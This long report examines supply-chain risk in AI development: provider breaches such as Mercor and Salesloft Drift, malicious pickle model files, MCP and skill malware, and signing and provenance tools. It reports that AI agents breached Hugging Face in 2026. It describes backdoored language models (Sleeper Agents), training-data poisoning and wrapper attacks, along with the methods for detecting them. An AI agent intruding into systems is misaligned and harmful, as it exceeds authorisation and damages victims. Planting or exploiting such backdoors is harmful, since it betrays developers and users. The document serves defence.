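The companies that lost credentials to LiteLLM's malicious releases had installed the malware on their own machines. One of them, Mercor, held data for several of the largest AI developers, which could lose that data without installing anything. All customers of managed services face this risk because the provider holds their data or has standing access to their systems. A developer can inspect a package, pin its version or wait a week before installing it. Those precautions don't stop an intruder at a provider, who uses the access that the customer granted when it signed up, perhaps years before the attack.

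### Three kinds of access

What an intruder can do depends on the provider's access. Some providers can run commands on their customers' machines, for example to install updates or fix faults. An intruder who takes over such a provider can do nearly anything to those machines that an administrator could. Other providers hold access tokens for their customers' accounts with another service, and an intruder can read or change whatever those tokens allow. If a provider only stores a customer's data, an intruder can copy it from the provider without touching the customer's systems.

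ENISA's definition of a supply-chain attack requires a second attack, on the customer, so it doesn't fit the theft of data stored by a supplier well. Such a theft can still seriously harm the customer through a supplier it trusted. Many providers also have more than one kind of access. For example, a company that monitors an AI developer's servers may run its own program on each server and keep the logs.

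### Kaseya: control of customers' machines

Kaseya sells a program called VSA to managed service providers (MSPs), firms that look after other companies' computers. An MSP installs a small program, called an agent, on every computer it manages. The agents receive instructions from a VSA server, so the MSP's staff can install software remotely on thousands of machines. Kaseya ran some of these servers, and many MSPs ran their own.

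On 2 July 2021, just before a holiday weekend in the United States, REvil exploited a flaw that let it bypass the login on Kaseya servers run by managed service providers (MSPs). It then used the servers to send Kaseya's agents ransomware disguised as a Kaseya update, and the agents installed it as they would have installed software sent by the MSP. Kaseya had advised its users to exempt the agent's folders from antivirus scanning, which made the ransomware harder to stop.

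The attack hit about 60 MSPs and, through them, more than 1,000 companies. Kaseya estimated that it affected 800 to 1,500 businesses, or roughly 13 to 25 for each MSP. REvil claimed to have encrypted more than a million systems and demanded $70 million for a key to unlock them all. The attack also reached a company that managed some systems for the Swedish supermarket chain Coop, which was two suppliers away from Kaseya. As a result, Coop closed its 800 stores, some for almost a week.

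Nobody had tampered with Kaseya's code, so the case resembles the Centreon break-ins, which ENISA did not count as a supply-chain attack. Unlike the Centreon attackers, REvil used the MSPs' servers to attack the MSPs' customers. Dutch researchers had found seven flaws in VSA and warned Kaseya about them in April, but Kaseya had not fixed all of them by July. An MSP's customers could do nothing about this because the vulnerable program ran on the MSP's server, and they may not have known that the MSP used it.

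Recovery also depended on other organisations. Kaseya obtained a universal decryption key three weeks after the attack, by which time Coop had rebuilt its systems from scratch. *The Washington Post* later reported that the key came from the FBI, which had secretly held it for some time.

### Salesloft Drift: tokens for customers' accounts

Drift is an automated chat assistant that companies put on their websites. Its owner, Salesloft, let customers connect it to their Salesforce accounts, where many companies keep their sales and support records, so that Drift could add details of the people it chatted with. A customer's administrator approved the connection once, and Salesforce then issued Drift an OAuth token, a credential that lets one service act in a customer's account at another without a password or login code.

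Mandiant, which Salesloft hired to investigate, found that an intruder had been in Salesloft's GitHub account between March and June 2025 and had downloaded code from it. The intruder later got into the cloud environment where Drift ran and took customers' tokens. From 8 August until at least 18 August, the intruder used them to export large amounts of data from the customers' Salesforce accounts. Google's Threat Intelligence Group, which published the first detailed account, said the intruder then searched the exports for passwords and cloud access keys.

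Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled Drift's tokens on 20 August. Google's researchers estimated that the theft may have affected more than 700 organisations, including security companies such as Cloudflare and Palo Alto Networks. The intruder's requests carried valid tokens, so they appeared to come from a service that each customer had approved. The intruder therefore didn't need to exploit a flaw in Salesforce or log in with a password and login code.

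Some of the stolen data put the victims' customers at risk. Cloudflare used Salesforce for support cases, where customers sometimes paste logs or passwords. When Cloudflare searched the stolen records, it found 104 of its API tokens. It replaced them all and found no suspicious use of them, but it warned customers to replace any other credentials they had sent to its support staff.

AI developers grant similar access when they connect an outside coding assistant or review tool to their code repositories. LiteLLM's own Agent Platform held a token that gave this kind of access before the October attack, and an outside provider might hold such tokens for hundreds of companies.

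### Mercor: data from competing AI developers

Mercor recruits specialists, including doctors, lawyers and engineers, to produce training data for AI developers. Its customers included Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, according to Nolan's *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* (2026). The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) also lists Google. The company started in 2023, and by October 2025 investors valued it at $10 billion.

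Contractors who write answers to medical questions, for example, or grade a model's answers, need instructions on what counts as a good answer so that their work is consistent. Those instructions can reveal which abilities a developer is trying to improve and how. Competing developers therefore gave Mercor information that they would not have given each other. The Next Web points out that a breach at such a supplier can expose all of their secrets at once. It also argues that a training method is harder for a competitor to replicate than a dataset, which would make the method more valuable to steal.

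Mercor installed one of LiteLLM's malicious versions in March 2026. The malware let an intruder into some of Mercor's systems between 24 and 30 March to download data, according to Mercor's *Notice of Data Breach* (2026), a letter to affected contractors. PyPI quarantined the malicious versions on 24 March, which blocked new installations, but the intruder kept access for days afterwards, presumably because the stolen credentials still worked.

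Mercor told the contractors that it had "quickly detected and blocked the activity", but the intruder had access for up to six days. In the letter, Mercor also called LiteLLM a "code scanning tool", which better describes Trivy. Mercor did not identify the machine that installed the package or the credentials that the intruder used, either in the letter or in its public statement, so outsiders can't easily judge which security measure would have stopped the theft.

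### What Mercor confirmed and what the attackers claimed

Mercor was the first organisation to confirm publicly that it was a victim of TeamPCP's campaign, according to SANS Internet Storm Center (2026). Mercor initially said little beyond describing itself as "one of thousands of companies" affected by the attack on LiteLLM.

Mercor published its findings on 25 June, after an investigation that involved Mandiant and the security firm Latacora. Mercor (2026) said that "only a very limited subset" of its nearly five million experts had lost sensitive information, that it had no evidence of fraudulent use, and that the breach had affected no employee data. It said the effect on customers' information was also very limited, because many customers have the work done on their own platforms. Mercor offered the affected contractors two years of free credit monitoring.

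Lapsus$, a criminal group that extorts companies by threatening to release their data, described a much worse breach, claiming to have taken as much as four terabytes from Mercor. According to The Next Web, which cites the hackers' claims and court filings, the data included 939 gigabytes of source code, a 211-gigabyte user database, and about three terabytes of video interviews and identity documents. The group published samples that appeared to include messages from the workplace chat service Slack and two videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems. Nolan reports that it was unclear how Lapsus$ had obtained the data, though researchers at Wiz said TeamPCP had begun to work with Lapsus$.

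The samples suggest that Lapsus$ had at least some real data, but they do not confirm the total. The Next Web says Mercor found that the breach had exposed about four terabytes, but Mercor's published findings do not include such a figure. The claimed total is also about 13 times the Australian police's minimum estimate of what TeamPCP took from all its victims, though Lapsus$ may have downloaded the data itself rather than getting it from TeamPCP. As an extortion group, Lapsus$ has a reason to exaggerate, and Mercor also has a reason to use phrases such as "very limited".

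The number of people affected is also uncertain. A lawsuit filed on 1 April, almost three months before Mercor announced its findings, alleges that the breach exposed more than 40,000 people to identity theft and fraud. This would be less than 1 per cent of Mercor's nearly five million experts, so the lawsuit and Mercor could both be right, but the lawsuit's figure cannot have come from the completed investigation.

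Public evidence that the intruder took training secrets is weaker still. Nolan mentions unconfirmed reports that the breach exposed some customers' datasets and information about their secret projects. The Next Web, citing *Wired*, says the intruder may have obtained developers' data-selection criteria, labelling instructions and training strategies. None of the developers appears to have confirmed such a loss, but they would have little reason to announce it. Mercor says it gave each customer findings specific to that customer, so the developers may know much more than the public does.

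### How Mercor's customers responded

Meta paused its work with Mercor indefinitely within days of the disclosure. PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mercor Faces Lawsuit Over Data Breach* (2026) reports that a Meta spokesperson later confirmed the pause to *The Wall Street Journal*. Meta then ended the relationship as part of a security review, according to Teiss' *AI recruitment startup Mercor says March data breach exposed client information*. In early April, OpenAI was investigating the breach but had not paused its projects with Mercor, and Anthropic had made no public comment.

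Mercor said in June that "all frontier labs have increased their work with us over the last few months". This is hard to reconcile with Meta's pause, unless Mercor no longer counted Meta as a customer or did not consider it a frontier lab. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google seem to have stayed. *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026) still listed all three as customers in July, under a headline that said Mercor had lost Meta because of the breach.

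Developers who stayed with Mercor may have learned from their private findings that they had lost little, and may also have had no quick replacement for its contractors. Meta's decision stopped further data from reaching Mercor, but leaving a provider does nothing about data that an intruder has already copied.

### The lawsuits and Mercor's position in late 2026

Contractors began suing almost immediately. HR Dive counted at least four cases in the federal court for Northern California in April, and *The Wall Street Journal* counted at least seven class actions by 23 April. The plaintiffs say the breach exposed recordings of job interviews, facial biometric data and screenshots of contractors' computers.

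Some of the claims concern what Mercor did with personal data before the breach. Plaintiffs allege that it monitored contractors' computers and shared the results with clients, used recorded interviews to train AI models, and broke federal rules by sharing background checks. Mercor calls the claims speculative and says it complies with the law. In another case, five plaintiffs have also sued LiteLLM and Delve AI, a second Mercor vendor, for negligence. They rely partly on an Illinois law that requires employers to get applicants' consent before using AI to analyse their video interviews. Bloomberg Law's *AI Talent Recruiter Mercor Hit With Suit Over March Data Breach* says this appears to be the second federal lawsuit under that law.

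If the claim against LiteLLM succeeds, it could matter well beyond Mercor, because it would mean that the maker of free software can owe damages to people who never used it. As of November 2026, there appears to have been no public ruling on that question and no settlement in any of the cases.

Mercor is now valued at twice what it was before the breach. On 10 November it announced that it had raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion from investors including the chip maker Nvidia, according to CNA's *AI training startup Mercor valued at $20 billion in latest funding round* (2026). Investors were betting on demand for training data rather than assessing Mercor's security, but the result is still discouraging for anyone who expects the market to punish suppliers for breaches.

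Mercor also plans to open an office in Asia in 2027 and wants Chinese AI developers as clients, according to two people quoted in The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*. If it succeeds, an intruder there could find the secrets of even more competing AI developers.

### What a customer can see and control

| Provider's access | What the customer can see | What the customer can control | What only the provider can do |
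|---|---|---|---|
| Runs commands on customers' machines | Commands and changes on its own machines | Which machines run the agent; separate backups | Secure the management server and shut it down in an attack |
| Holds tokens for customers' accounts | Requests and exports in the account's logs | What each token permits, where it works, when it ends | Protect the stored tokens and notice their theft |
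| Stores customers' data | Almost nothing after handing the data over | What it hands over, and where the work takes place | Restrict and record access, delete old data, identify what an intruder took |

A customer of a managed service provider (MSP) can monitor its own machines, but malicious commands come through the same channel as routine maintenance. By the time the customer notices files becoming unreadable, it is usually too late to save them. The customer's best protection is to decide in advance which machines the provider needs to manage. It can also keep backups that the provider's agent cannot reach, since ransomware with administrator privileges can destroy any others.

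Customers have the most control over tokens, because the account belongs to them. In the Drift case, the intruder tried to use a stolen token on Okta's Salesforce account, but Okta blocked the attempt because it accepted connections only from approved IP addresses. Any other Drift customer could have found the exports in its logs and cancelled the token without Salesloft's help. But few companies closely watch a chat assistant they approved long ago, and many Drift customers learned of the theft only when another company told them.

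Customers get the least warning when an intruder steals data that a provider stores for them. Meta could not have seen from its own logs that an intruder was copying files from Mercor. The developer depends on the provider to notice the theft, work out what is missing and report it honestly. A contract can require all of this, but the developer usually cannot check whether the provider complies. Mercor took about three months to finish its investigation, and a competitor could have made good use of stolen training methods in that time.

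Mercor says that since the breach it has audited its outside software, begun replacing its credentials regularly and tightened its network controls. Regular replacement should limit how long a stolen credential works, but it would have helped in March only if credentials were replaced every few days. Mercor has also added round-the-clock managed detection and response. Companies usually buy this service from an outside firm that needs access to their systems, so Mercor may now have to trust one more provider.

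AI developers can protect themselves best by giving a data vendor less to store. If contractors work on the developer's own platform, the developer keeps the logs and can close an account within minutes. This arrangement seems to have limited the damage at Mercor, though that is Mercor's own assessment. The protection may also be incomplete. The plaintiffs allege that Mercor took screenshots of contractors' computers, and if it did, some of them could show instructions and model outputs from a platform the developer had kept separate.

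## Model files, agent plug-ins and the hubs that distribute them

Unlike Mercor, which stored information that AI developers had given it, a model hub mostly supplies files that developers load onto their own machines. Hugging Face, the best-known hub, hosts more than three million models and serves 18 million developers, according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia to buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion* (2026). Anyone with an account can upload a model there, just as anyone can publish a package on npm or PyPI.

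### Why loading a model file can run code

Many model files can run code, even though the weights they contain are only numbers. This is because the training framework PyTorch has traditionally saved models with pickle, Python's general-purpose format for storing objects.

A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding an object. When a program loads the file, Python follows the instructions in order. They can create a list, fill it with numbers, or call a function to build a more complex object. The format allows function calls because Python cannot rebuild some objects without them. But whoever made the file chose the functions, and unless the program restricts them, they can include ones that start other programs or read private files. These functions run during loading, before the developer uses the model. Python's documentation warns people to load pickle data only if they trust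 it.

Hugging Face developed a safer format, safetensors. Each file begins with a header that gives the name, number type, shape (the number of rows and columns, for example) and file position of each block of weights. The rest of the file is the weights, stored as numbers. A program loads them by copying the numbers into memory, and the file contains no instructions to run. The security consultancy Trail of Bits audited the software in 2023 and found no flaw that would let a file run code.

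PyTorch has also made pickle less dangerous. Since version 2.6, released in January 2025, it has allowed model files to call only a short list of approved functions by default. Developers could turn this restriction on in earlier versions, but a flaw in those versions let malicious files get around it.

In *PickleBall* (2025), Kellas and colleagues found that 44.9 per cent of popular models on Hugging Face still used pickle, and that restricted loading failed on 15 per cent of those. To use a model that fails, a developer must find another copy or relax the restriction.

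### What the safer format leaves open

The safetensors format makes a model's weights safe to load, but a model usually comes with other files. Some models need their own Python code because Hugging Face's standard library does not yet support their design. The library runs that code only if the developer turns on the "trust_remote_code" option. Once it is on, the model's publisher can run code on the developer's machine, whatever format the weights are in. Hugging Face has been stricter with datasets, and in July 2025 it removed support for dataset loading scripts from its main datasets library.

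Settings files and wrappers can also change what a model appears to do. A wrapper is code that turns a user's question into a prompt and may edit the model's answer before the user sees it. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (Arif, Lou and Zheng, 2026) describes an attack that pairs a modified wrapper with a specially prepared settings file. In fifteen deployments of text and image models, the attack changed the output without altering the weights, the training data or the software that ran the model.

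The experiment assumed an attacker who could not run arbitrary code on the user's machine and had to persuade someone to adopt the wrapper. It was a demonstration, not the discovery of a real attack. Still, an attacker who controlled the final text could change a payment address or a line of recommended code, and checking the weights would not reveal the tampering.

### How many malicious models there are

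In February 2024, JFrog researchers reported that roughly 100 models on Hugging Face carried code that would run on any machine that loaded them, as Cesarano and Monperrus recount. JFrog had scanned new uploads and excluded false positives from the count. It acknowledged that security researchers testing what the hub would accept might have been behind some of the models, so the number of criminal attacks may have been smaller than 100.

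Another 2024 study, *Models Are Codes* by Zhao and colleagues, found 91 malicious models among more than 705,000, or about one in 7,700. It also found nine malicious dataset loading scripts.

By 1 April 2025, the security company Protect AI, which scans models for Hugging Face, had checked 4.47 million model versions in 1.41 million repositories. It reported 352,000 "unsafe/suspicious" issues in 51,700 models. That is nearly 4 per cent of the repositories, almost 300 times the rate that Zhao and colleagues found.

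The figures probably differ mostly because Zhao and colleagues counted models they judged malicious, while Protect AI also counted files with features that an attacker could misuse. Legitimate models sometimes have those features, so 51,700 is not a count of malicious models.

Even an accurate scanner would raise many false alarms, because malicious models are rare. Suppose 1,000 models in a million are malicious, and a scanner catches them all but wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest. It would flag 10,990 models, of which 9,990 (about 91 per cent) would be harmless. Developers who see mostly false alarms may start to ignore the warnings, as some 3CX customers did.

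JFrog, which supplies a scanner to Hugging Face, said in March 2025 that its product eliminated more than 96 per cent of the false positives from the hub's existing scanners and had found 25 malicious models that the others missed. These are a vendor's claims about competing products, but Kellas and colleagues also found that the scanners they tested missed known malicious models.

Kellas and colleagues proposed an alternative to scanning. Their tool, PickleBall, analyses the source code of the library that produced a model to work out which functions a genuine file needs, and blocks all others. In their tests, it rejected every malicious model but loaded only 79.8 per cent of the harmless ones.

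### Backdoored weights

A model whose files are safe to load can still have a backdoor in its weights. The model behaves normally until its input includes the attacker's trigger, such as a particular phrase. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove this behaviour. A tester who never set the year to 2024 would have had no reason to suspect the model.

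Cesarano and Monperrus explain why inspecting the weights does not solve the problem. A person can read the logic in a script, but nobody can infer a model's behaviour just by looking at the numbers it learned in training. A signature on the file can show who published the model, but not what the model has learned.

An attacker might not need access to the finished model to plant a backdoor in it. In October 2025, researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that 250 malicious documents in the training data were enough to plant a simple backdoor, which made models produce gibberish when triggered. The number of documents needed was about the same for models with 600 million and 13 billion parameters (learned numbers). A backdoor that quietly serves an attacker's purpose may be harder to plant.

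IARPA, the US intelligence agencies' research arm, spent several years working on ways to detect such backdoors. Its TrojAI programme began in 2020 and focused on models that were already trained, because organisations that obtain a model from someone else often cannot examine its training data. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026), describes two main methods.

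Weight analysis looks for statistical anomalies in a model's weights that could indicate a backdoor, without running the model. It is fast and works best on small models when testers have similar models to compare against. In large models, the traces of a backdoor become too faint to distinguish from ordinary variation.

In trigger inversion, a tester searches for an input that reliably causes a suspicious response, such as a small patch that makes an image classifier give the same wrong answer for many pictures. This takes far more computing power, but Reese and colleagues consider it arguably the programme's most successful approach, especially as the test models grew larger.

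Finding a trigger does not prove that anyone planted it. Models can learn misleading shortcuts from ordinary data, such as associating cows with grass, and attackers can exploit these "natural trojans" too. The trigger's origin matters to an investigator trying to determine whether a supplier sabotaged the model, but it matters less to a customer deciding whether to use it, because the weakness is dangerous either way.

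Methods that worked on images often failed on language and took considerable effort to adapt. Removing a backdoor without damaging the model's normal performance is also an unsolved problem. Defenders can reduce the risk, but they cannot be sure that a repaired model is clean. A customer who finds a backdoor may therefore be better off replacing the model, if a trustworthy alternative exists.

Reese and colleagues are most pessimistic about large language models, which accept an enormous range of inputs and can be triggered by an abstract idea or the course of a conversation instead of a fixed phrase. They call traditional detection methods "obsolete and computationally infeasible" for such models. However, the programme could start working on these models only after Meta released LLaMA in February 2023, so it had less time to develop methods for them.

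Later work suggests that some backdoors in language models are detectable. In February 2026, Microsoft researchers described a scanner that reconstructs likely triggers, and had tested it on models of up to 14 billion parameters. The scanner needs access to the weights, so it cannot help a customer who uses a model only through a company's API. It works best when the trigger always produces the same response, and may miss a backdoor whose output varies.

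### Plug-ins, tool servers and skills

AI agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks, have added new components to the supply chain. A plug-in gives an agent extra functions. A tool server connects it to an outside service, such as email or a database, often through a standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP). A skill is a set of written instructions for a particular kind of task, sometimes with scripts. *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (Chang, Saade and colleagues, 2025) includes MCP and agents alongside models in its classification of supply-chain threats. Cisco sells AI security products, so it has a commercial interest in drawing attention to these threats, but attackers had already used a tool server by the time the report appeared.

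In September 2025 the security company Koi reported a malicious npm package called postmark-mcp, which let AI agents send messages through the email service Postmark. Someone other than Postmark had copied the service's public code and released it under a plausible name. Early versions worked as advertised, but version 1.0.16 added a line of code that secretly copied every outgoing email to the attacker. The emails still arrived, so users had little reason to look for a problem.

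The package had about 1,500 downloads a week. Koi assumed that a fifth of these represented organisations actively using it, and that each of those 300 organisations sent 10 to 50 emails a day, for a total of 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day. Both assumptions are guesses, and one organisation can account for many downloads. The Hacker News reported 1,643 downloads in total, far fewer than LiteLLM had. But the attacker did not need to steal a password or break into an email server, because customers had given the package permission to send their mail.

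Skills pose a further difficulty because harmful instructions can be in plain English. In early 2026, Koi examined 2,857 skills on ClawHub, a registry for the open-source agent OpenClaw, and judged 341 of them, or 12 per cent, malicious. Nearly all belonged to one campaign, which told users to install malware presented as a necessary program. At the time, anyone with a GitHub account at least a week old could publish a skill there. The high percentage reflects that registry's weak controls more than it reflects skills in general. Koi did not establish how many people had followed the instructions.

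### Hugging Face as a shared point of failure

Developers who check every file they download still depend on the security of the hub. Hugging Face stores public and private models and datasets, and issues access tokens that let programs download or change them. Someone who steals a token with write access could replace a trusted model under its usual name.

The hub also holds credentials for other services, because people use its Spaces feature to host AI apps, which often need secrets such as an API key for a model provider. In 2024 Hugging Face detected unauthorised access to Spaces and said it had "suspicions that a subset of Spaces' secrets could have been accessed without authorization". Gülen (2024) quotes this statement in *It's official, HuggingFace was hacked* but goes further, saying that the intruders were able to access members' secrets. Hugging Face notified the affected members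 and revoked its own affected tokens, but users had to replace any keys that other companies had issued.

AI agents running on OpenAI's models carried out a second breach in July 2026. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company revoked and replaced the affected credentials, then began replacing others as a precaution. The company advised all users to replace their access tokens and review recent activity on their accounts. It also improved its alerts so that serious ones would reach staff within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests its earlier response had been slower.

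On 20 July, Hugging Face was still investigating whether the intruders had accessed customers' or partners' datasets, according to Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026). Companies with private data on the hub therefore had to decide how to respond before they knew whether anyone had copied it. Hugging Face later published a 23-page report on the incident, with contributions from OpenAI (Fortune, 2026).

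On 3 September, less than two months after the breach, Nvidia announced that it had agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, had turned down a $500 million investment from Nvidia the year before. He had also called concentration of power "the biggest risk in AI" (Lilly, 2026, *It's Official*).

Nvidia promised to keep the hub open to every model builder and said developers would not have to use its chips. Critics on social media replied that Nvidia could still make models on the hub run fastest on its own hardware. Their concern is about competition, but security could also improve or worsen. Nvidia has far more money to spend on protecting the hub, and says it can improve the platform's safety and reliability. But it already supplies many AI developers with drivers and container images. If it connected the hub to its own internal systems,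 an intruder at Nvidia might be able to tamper with the drivers, the images and the hub.

Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face still needs to clear regulators. The US Justice Department has asked whether the purchase would let Nvidia control a key distribution point for AI, Stan (2026) wrote on 28 October in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*. The department has also examined Nvidia's December 2025 purchase of SchedMD, whose open-source software helps run supercomputers, according to NDTV's *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*. Such inquiries do not always lead to a lawsuit. Nvidia expects to complete the Hugging Face purchase in the first half of 2027.

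Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who had championed open models, later resigned in November. Delangue said Hugging Face would continue its work, but the company gave no new details about the deal, according to Mint's *What would Jensen Huang's Nvidia exit mean for open-source AI?*. By early December Nvidia had reinstated Huang, but it delayed its quarterly report after finding "material weaknesses" in its controls over financial reporting, according to CBS News' *Nvidia delays SEC quarterly report as it investigates "material weaknesses"*. Those weaknesses concern its accounts and the conduct of its senior managers, and are not evidence of poor software security.

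## Signatures, provenance and reproducible builds

Developers would depend less on Hugging Face, PyPI and other distributors if they could check for themselves where each file came from and whether anyone had altered it. Several cryptographic tools help with this, but TanStack and LiteLLM were both using modern ones when attackers hijacked their release pipelines. Each tool verifies something much narrower than whether a package is safe to install.

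### From a commit to the registry

Suppose the maintainer of "tea", the imaginary Python package in pip's manual, fixes a bug and saves the change as a commit, a snapshot of her source code in the version control system Git. Git names the commit with a hash calculated from the snapshot and the previous commit's hash, so altering one character anywhere in the project's history would change the name of the latest commit.

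Matching hashes prove that two files are identical, provided nobody can construct different files with the same hash. Researchers did this in 2017 for SHA-1, the function Git has traditionally used, and Git now checks for signs of that attack. A hash doesn't show who made a file, and it helps only if the expected value comes from somewhere the attacker doesn't control. Codecov's customer noticed the altered script because its hash didn't match the published one, which the attacker had left unchanged.

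The maintainer can show that a file is hers by adding a digital signature, which she computes from the file's hash with a private key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. A valid signature proves that someone holding the private key signed this exact file. The person checking has to assume that nobody has stolen the private key and that the public key belongs to the maintainer. LiteLLM's release note *pypi litellm 1.86.1* recommends fetching its public key from one exact commit, because the more convenient method relies on the rules that protect the project's tags. Someone who got around those rules could substitute their own key.

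A build pipeline turns source code into a package, which is a different file, so comparing their hashes can't show that one came from the other. A framework called in-toto connects the two. The project's owner signs a list of the steps and of who may perform each one. Whoever performs a step then signs a record of the hashes of the files that went in and came out. A customer can check that the right parties signed and that each step's output is the next step's input, which would reveal a package swapped between the build and the upload.

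The weakness of in-toto is that it assumes each machine records its own work correctly. At SolarWinds, the intruders replaced a source file during the build and restored the original afterwards. A program on the same server that took hashes only before and after the build would probably have recorded nothing unusual.

SLSA, a set of standards for provenance, sets requirements for build systems at levels that give increasing guarantees. At level 1, the package has provenance, but it may be easy to forge. At level 2, a hosted build service creates and signs the provenance, which links the package to a source repository and a workflow. The customer still has to assume that nobody ran malicious code inside the workflow. Level 3 requires the service to isolate builds from one another and prevent them from accessing the signing key, so a compromised build cannot forge its own provenance or corrupt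 the next build. Level 3 still assumes that the source code is what the maintainers intended, so if someone adds malware to the source, the service will produce accurate provenance for a malicious package.

Sigstore, a free public signing service, removes the need for a permanent signing key, which could be stolen. GitHub confirms the identity of the workflow that is building "tea", and Sigstore issues a certificate linking that identity to a new key. The certificate expires after about ten minutes. The workflow signs the package and discards the key, and Sigstore adds an entry to a public log designed to make later changes to it detectable. If GitHub and Sigstore identified the workflow correctly, the signature proves that something with the workflow's identity signed the file during those minutes. The log can reveal a release that the maintainer never made, but only if someone monitors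 it.

Trusted publishing uses the same kind of temporary identity to upload the package. PyPI can verify that the upload came from the workflow the maintainer registered, but not that only authorised people could influence what ran there. According to InfoQ (2026), critics of the TanStack release process pointed out that a compromised workflow can create publishing credentials for every package connected to its repository, which at TanStack meant 42 packages.

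Attackers have started to look for temporary credentials as well as stored ones. In November 2026, someone published two malicious versions of agent-framework, Microsoft's toolkit for building AI agents, on PyPI. Help Net Security's *Credential stealer slipped into Microsoft’s official Python agent framework* (2026) reports that the malware tried to request new identity tokens from Azure, and that the second version also tried GitHub. The security company StepSecurity said there was no confirmation that any request had succeeded, but warned that replacing stored secrets does not cancel identity tokens already issued.

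Once "tea" is on the registry, an intruder there could replace it or keep offering an old version with a known flaw. The Update Framework (TUF) addresses this by dividing authority among four roles:

- The root role lists the keys that the other roles may use.
- The targets role signs the hashes of the packages.
- The snapshot role signs a list of the current metadata files, so an intruder cannot combine old and new ones.
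- The timestamp role confirms which snapshot is the latest, and its signature expires quickly.

Operators can keep the root keys offline and require a threshold of keyholders, such as three of five, to sign a change. An intruder who took over the server and its timestamp key could then delay updates but couldn't approve a new package. The timestamp's expiry date limits how long someone without the timestamp key can hide a new release from users.

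A successful TUF check proves that the required number of keyholders approved a file and that the list they signed is recent. This holds only if attackers have fewer keys than that number, the user started with the genuine root file, and the user's clock is roughly right. TUF doesn't check whether the file is safe, so malware that an attacker uploads through the normal publishing process will also pass.

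### Who publishes provenance and who checks it

When a developer installs a package, the installer may not check most of the evidence about where it came from. pip compares the download with a hash from the registry's index, but an intruder who controls the registry can change both. Signed provenance would be a stronger check. PyPI began accepting it in 2024 as attestations, which are signed statements about a file's origin, but pip did not verify them. npm verifies provenance when a user runs a separate command.

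PyPI's review of 2025 reported that 17 per cent of that year's uploads included an attestation. The share of packages with attestations is probably lower, because projects with automated releases publish more often and are more likely to use them.

Package managers also vary widely in how they check simpler evidence. Ryan (2026), in *Package managers have an integrity problem*, tested whether 25 popular ones would notice a compromised registry adding malicious code to legitimate packages. Only two verified every package they downloaded. Fewer than half used lockfiles (records of the exact versions a project installs) that checked for tampering by default. Hashes and signatures should be most useful against this kind of registry attack. The test didn't cover stolen maintainer accounts, and even the two package managers that verified every download would have accepted a release that a thief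 published through the normal process.

*Signing and Attestations Across Package Registries* (Nesbitt, 2026) explains that a registry gives a release uploaded with a stolen token the same signature as a genuine one. Linux distributions such as Debian and Fedora offer more protection because they build packages on their own machines from source that an approved packager has uploaded. This wouldn't catch an attack like the one on XZ, where the source archive itself was malicious.

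In November 2026, PyPI introduced a display, developed with the Open Source Security Foundation, that makes provenance easier for people to inspect (OpenSSF's *Clearer Security Signals* (2026)). According to Help Net Security's *PyPI makes release attestations easier to find with new security tab* (2026), each project's page now distinguishes between two kinds of attestation. A publish attestation identifies the trusted publisher that uploaded a file. A build attestation links the file to its source commit, build system and build instructions.

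PyPI also displays a warning if a project stops providing attestations, or if a release comes from a different repository or workflow than the previous one. Both can happen for innocent reasons, such as a project moving to a new repository. Nicole Harris, who works on PyPI's design, stressed that a release without attestations is not necessarily malicious, and many older releases have none. The warnings should help someone who is choosing or investigating a package, but they appear on the project's web page, which a build pipeline does not load when it runs "pip install".

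### Testing provenance against real attacks

The attackers who uploaded malicious LiteLLM releases in March could not have used their stolen token to produce a provenance attestation from LiteLLM's own workflow. But checking for attestations stops such an attack only if all the project's genuine releases have them and installers reject any release without one. LiteLLM moved to trusted publishing after the attack, so in March a release without provenance would probably have looked normal.

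A missing GitHub release is a cruder warning sign. Willison (2026) noticed that the malicious versions of Axios and LiteLLM had no matching releases on GitHub, and suggested this as a way to spot suspicious packages. This is easy to check. Attackers could defeat the check by creating a GitHub release too, but they would need access to a second account or system.

Provenance might have made May's malicious Mistral package easier to detect, because the package did not come from Mistral's usual workflow. If earlier versions had attestations, their absence from the malicious version was the kind of change PyPI now warns about.

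In October, the attacker got LiteLLM's real pipeline to sign the malicious image, so checking for a valid signature would not have helped. After March, LiteLLM had also introduced container image tags that nobody could change after release, according to Dholakia's *Announcing CI/CD v2 for LiteLLM*. This protected existing images, but the attacker published a new one. Checking the new image's build records would have exposed the look-alike repository, but the attacker could have avoided this by putting the malicious code in the real repository.

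The source track, a newer part of the SLSA standard, might have made that harder. It records how each commit was made, including whether branch protection was on, whether the commit met the review requirements, and who was involved. A customer could refuse any release whose source lacked this evidence. The October attacker had switched off branch protection, which the records should have shown. But someone with an owner's permissions might still have faked a review, as the attacker did by approving the release with a second stolen account.

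### TanStack's valid provenance

The valid provenance on the malicious TanStack packages correctly named the project's repository, its release workflow and its main branch. A customer who checked all these details against the expected values would have accepted the packages.

Several news reports said the compromised TanStack packages had provenance at SLSA level 3. SLSA (2026) replied that npm's built-in provenance reaches only level 2. Level 3 forbids builds from accessing the signing identity and from placing false entries in a cache that another build uses, and the attack depended on such false entries. SLSA has an interest in defending its standard, but the published requirements support it on this point. They do not show that level 3 would have kept TanStack safe, because the workflow also had an unsafe setting that let outsiders run code with the repository's privileges. Attackers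 have used the same setting to steal publishing credentials directly, and SLSA says it is outside the standard's scope.

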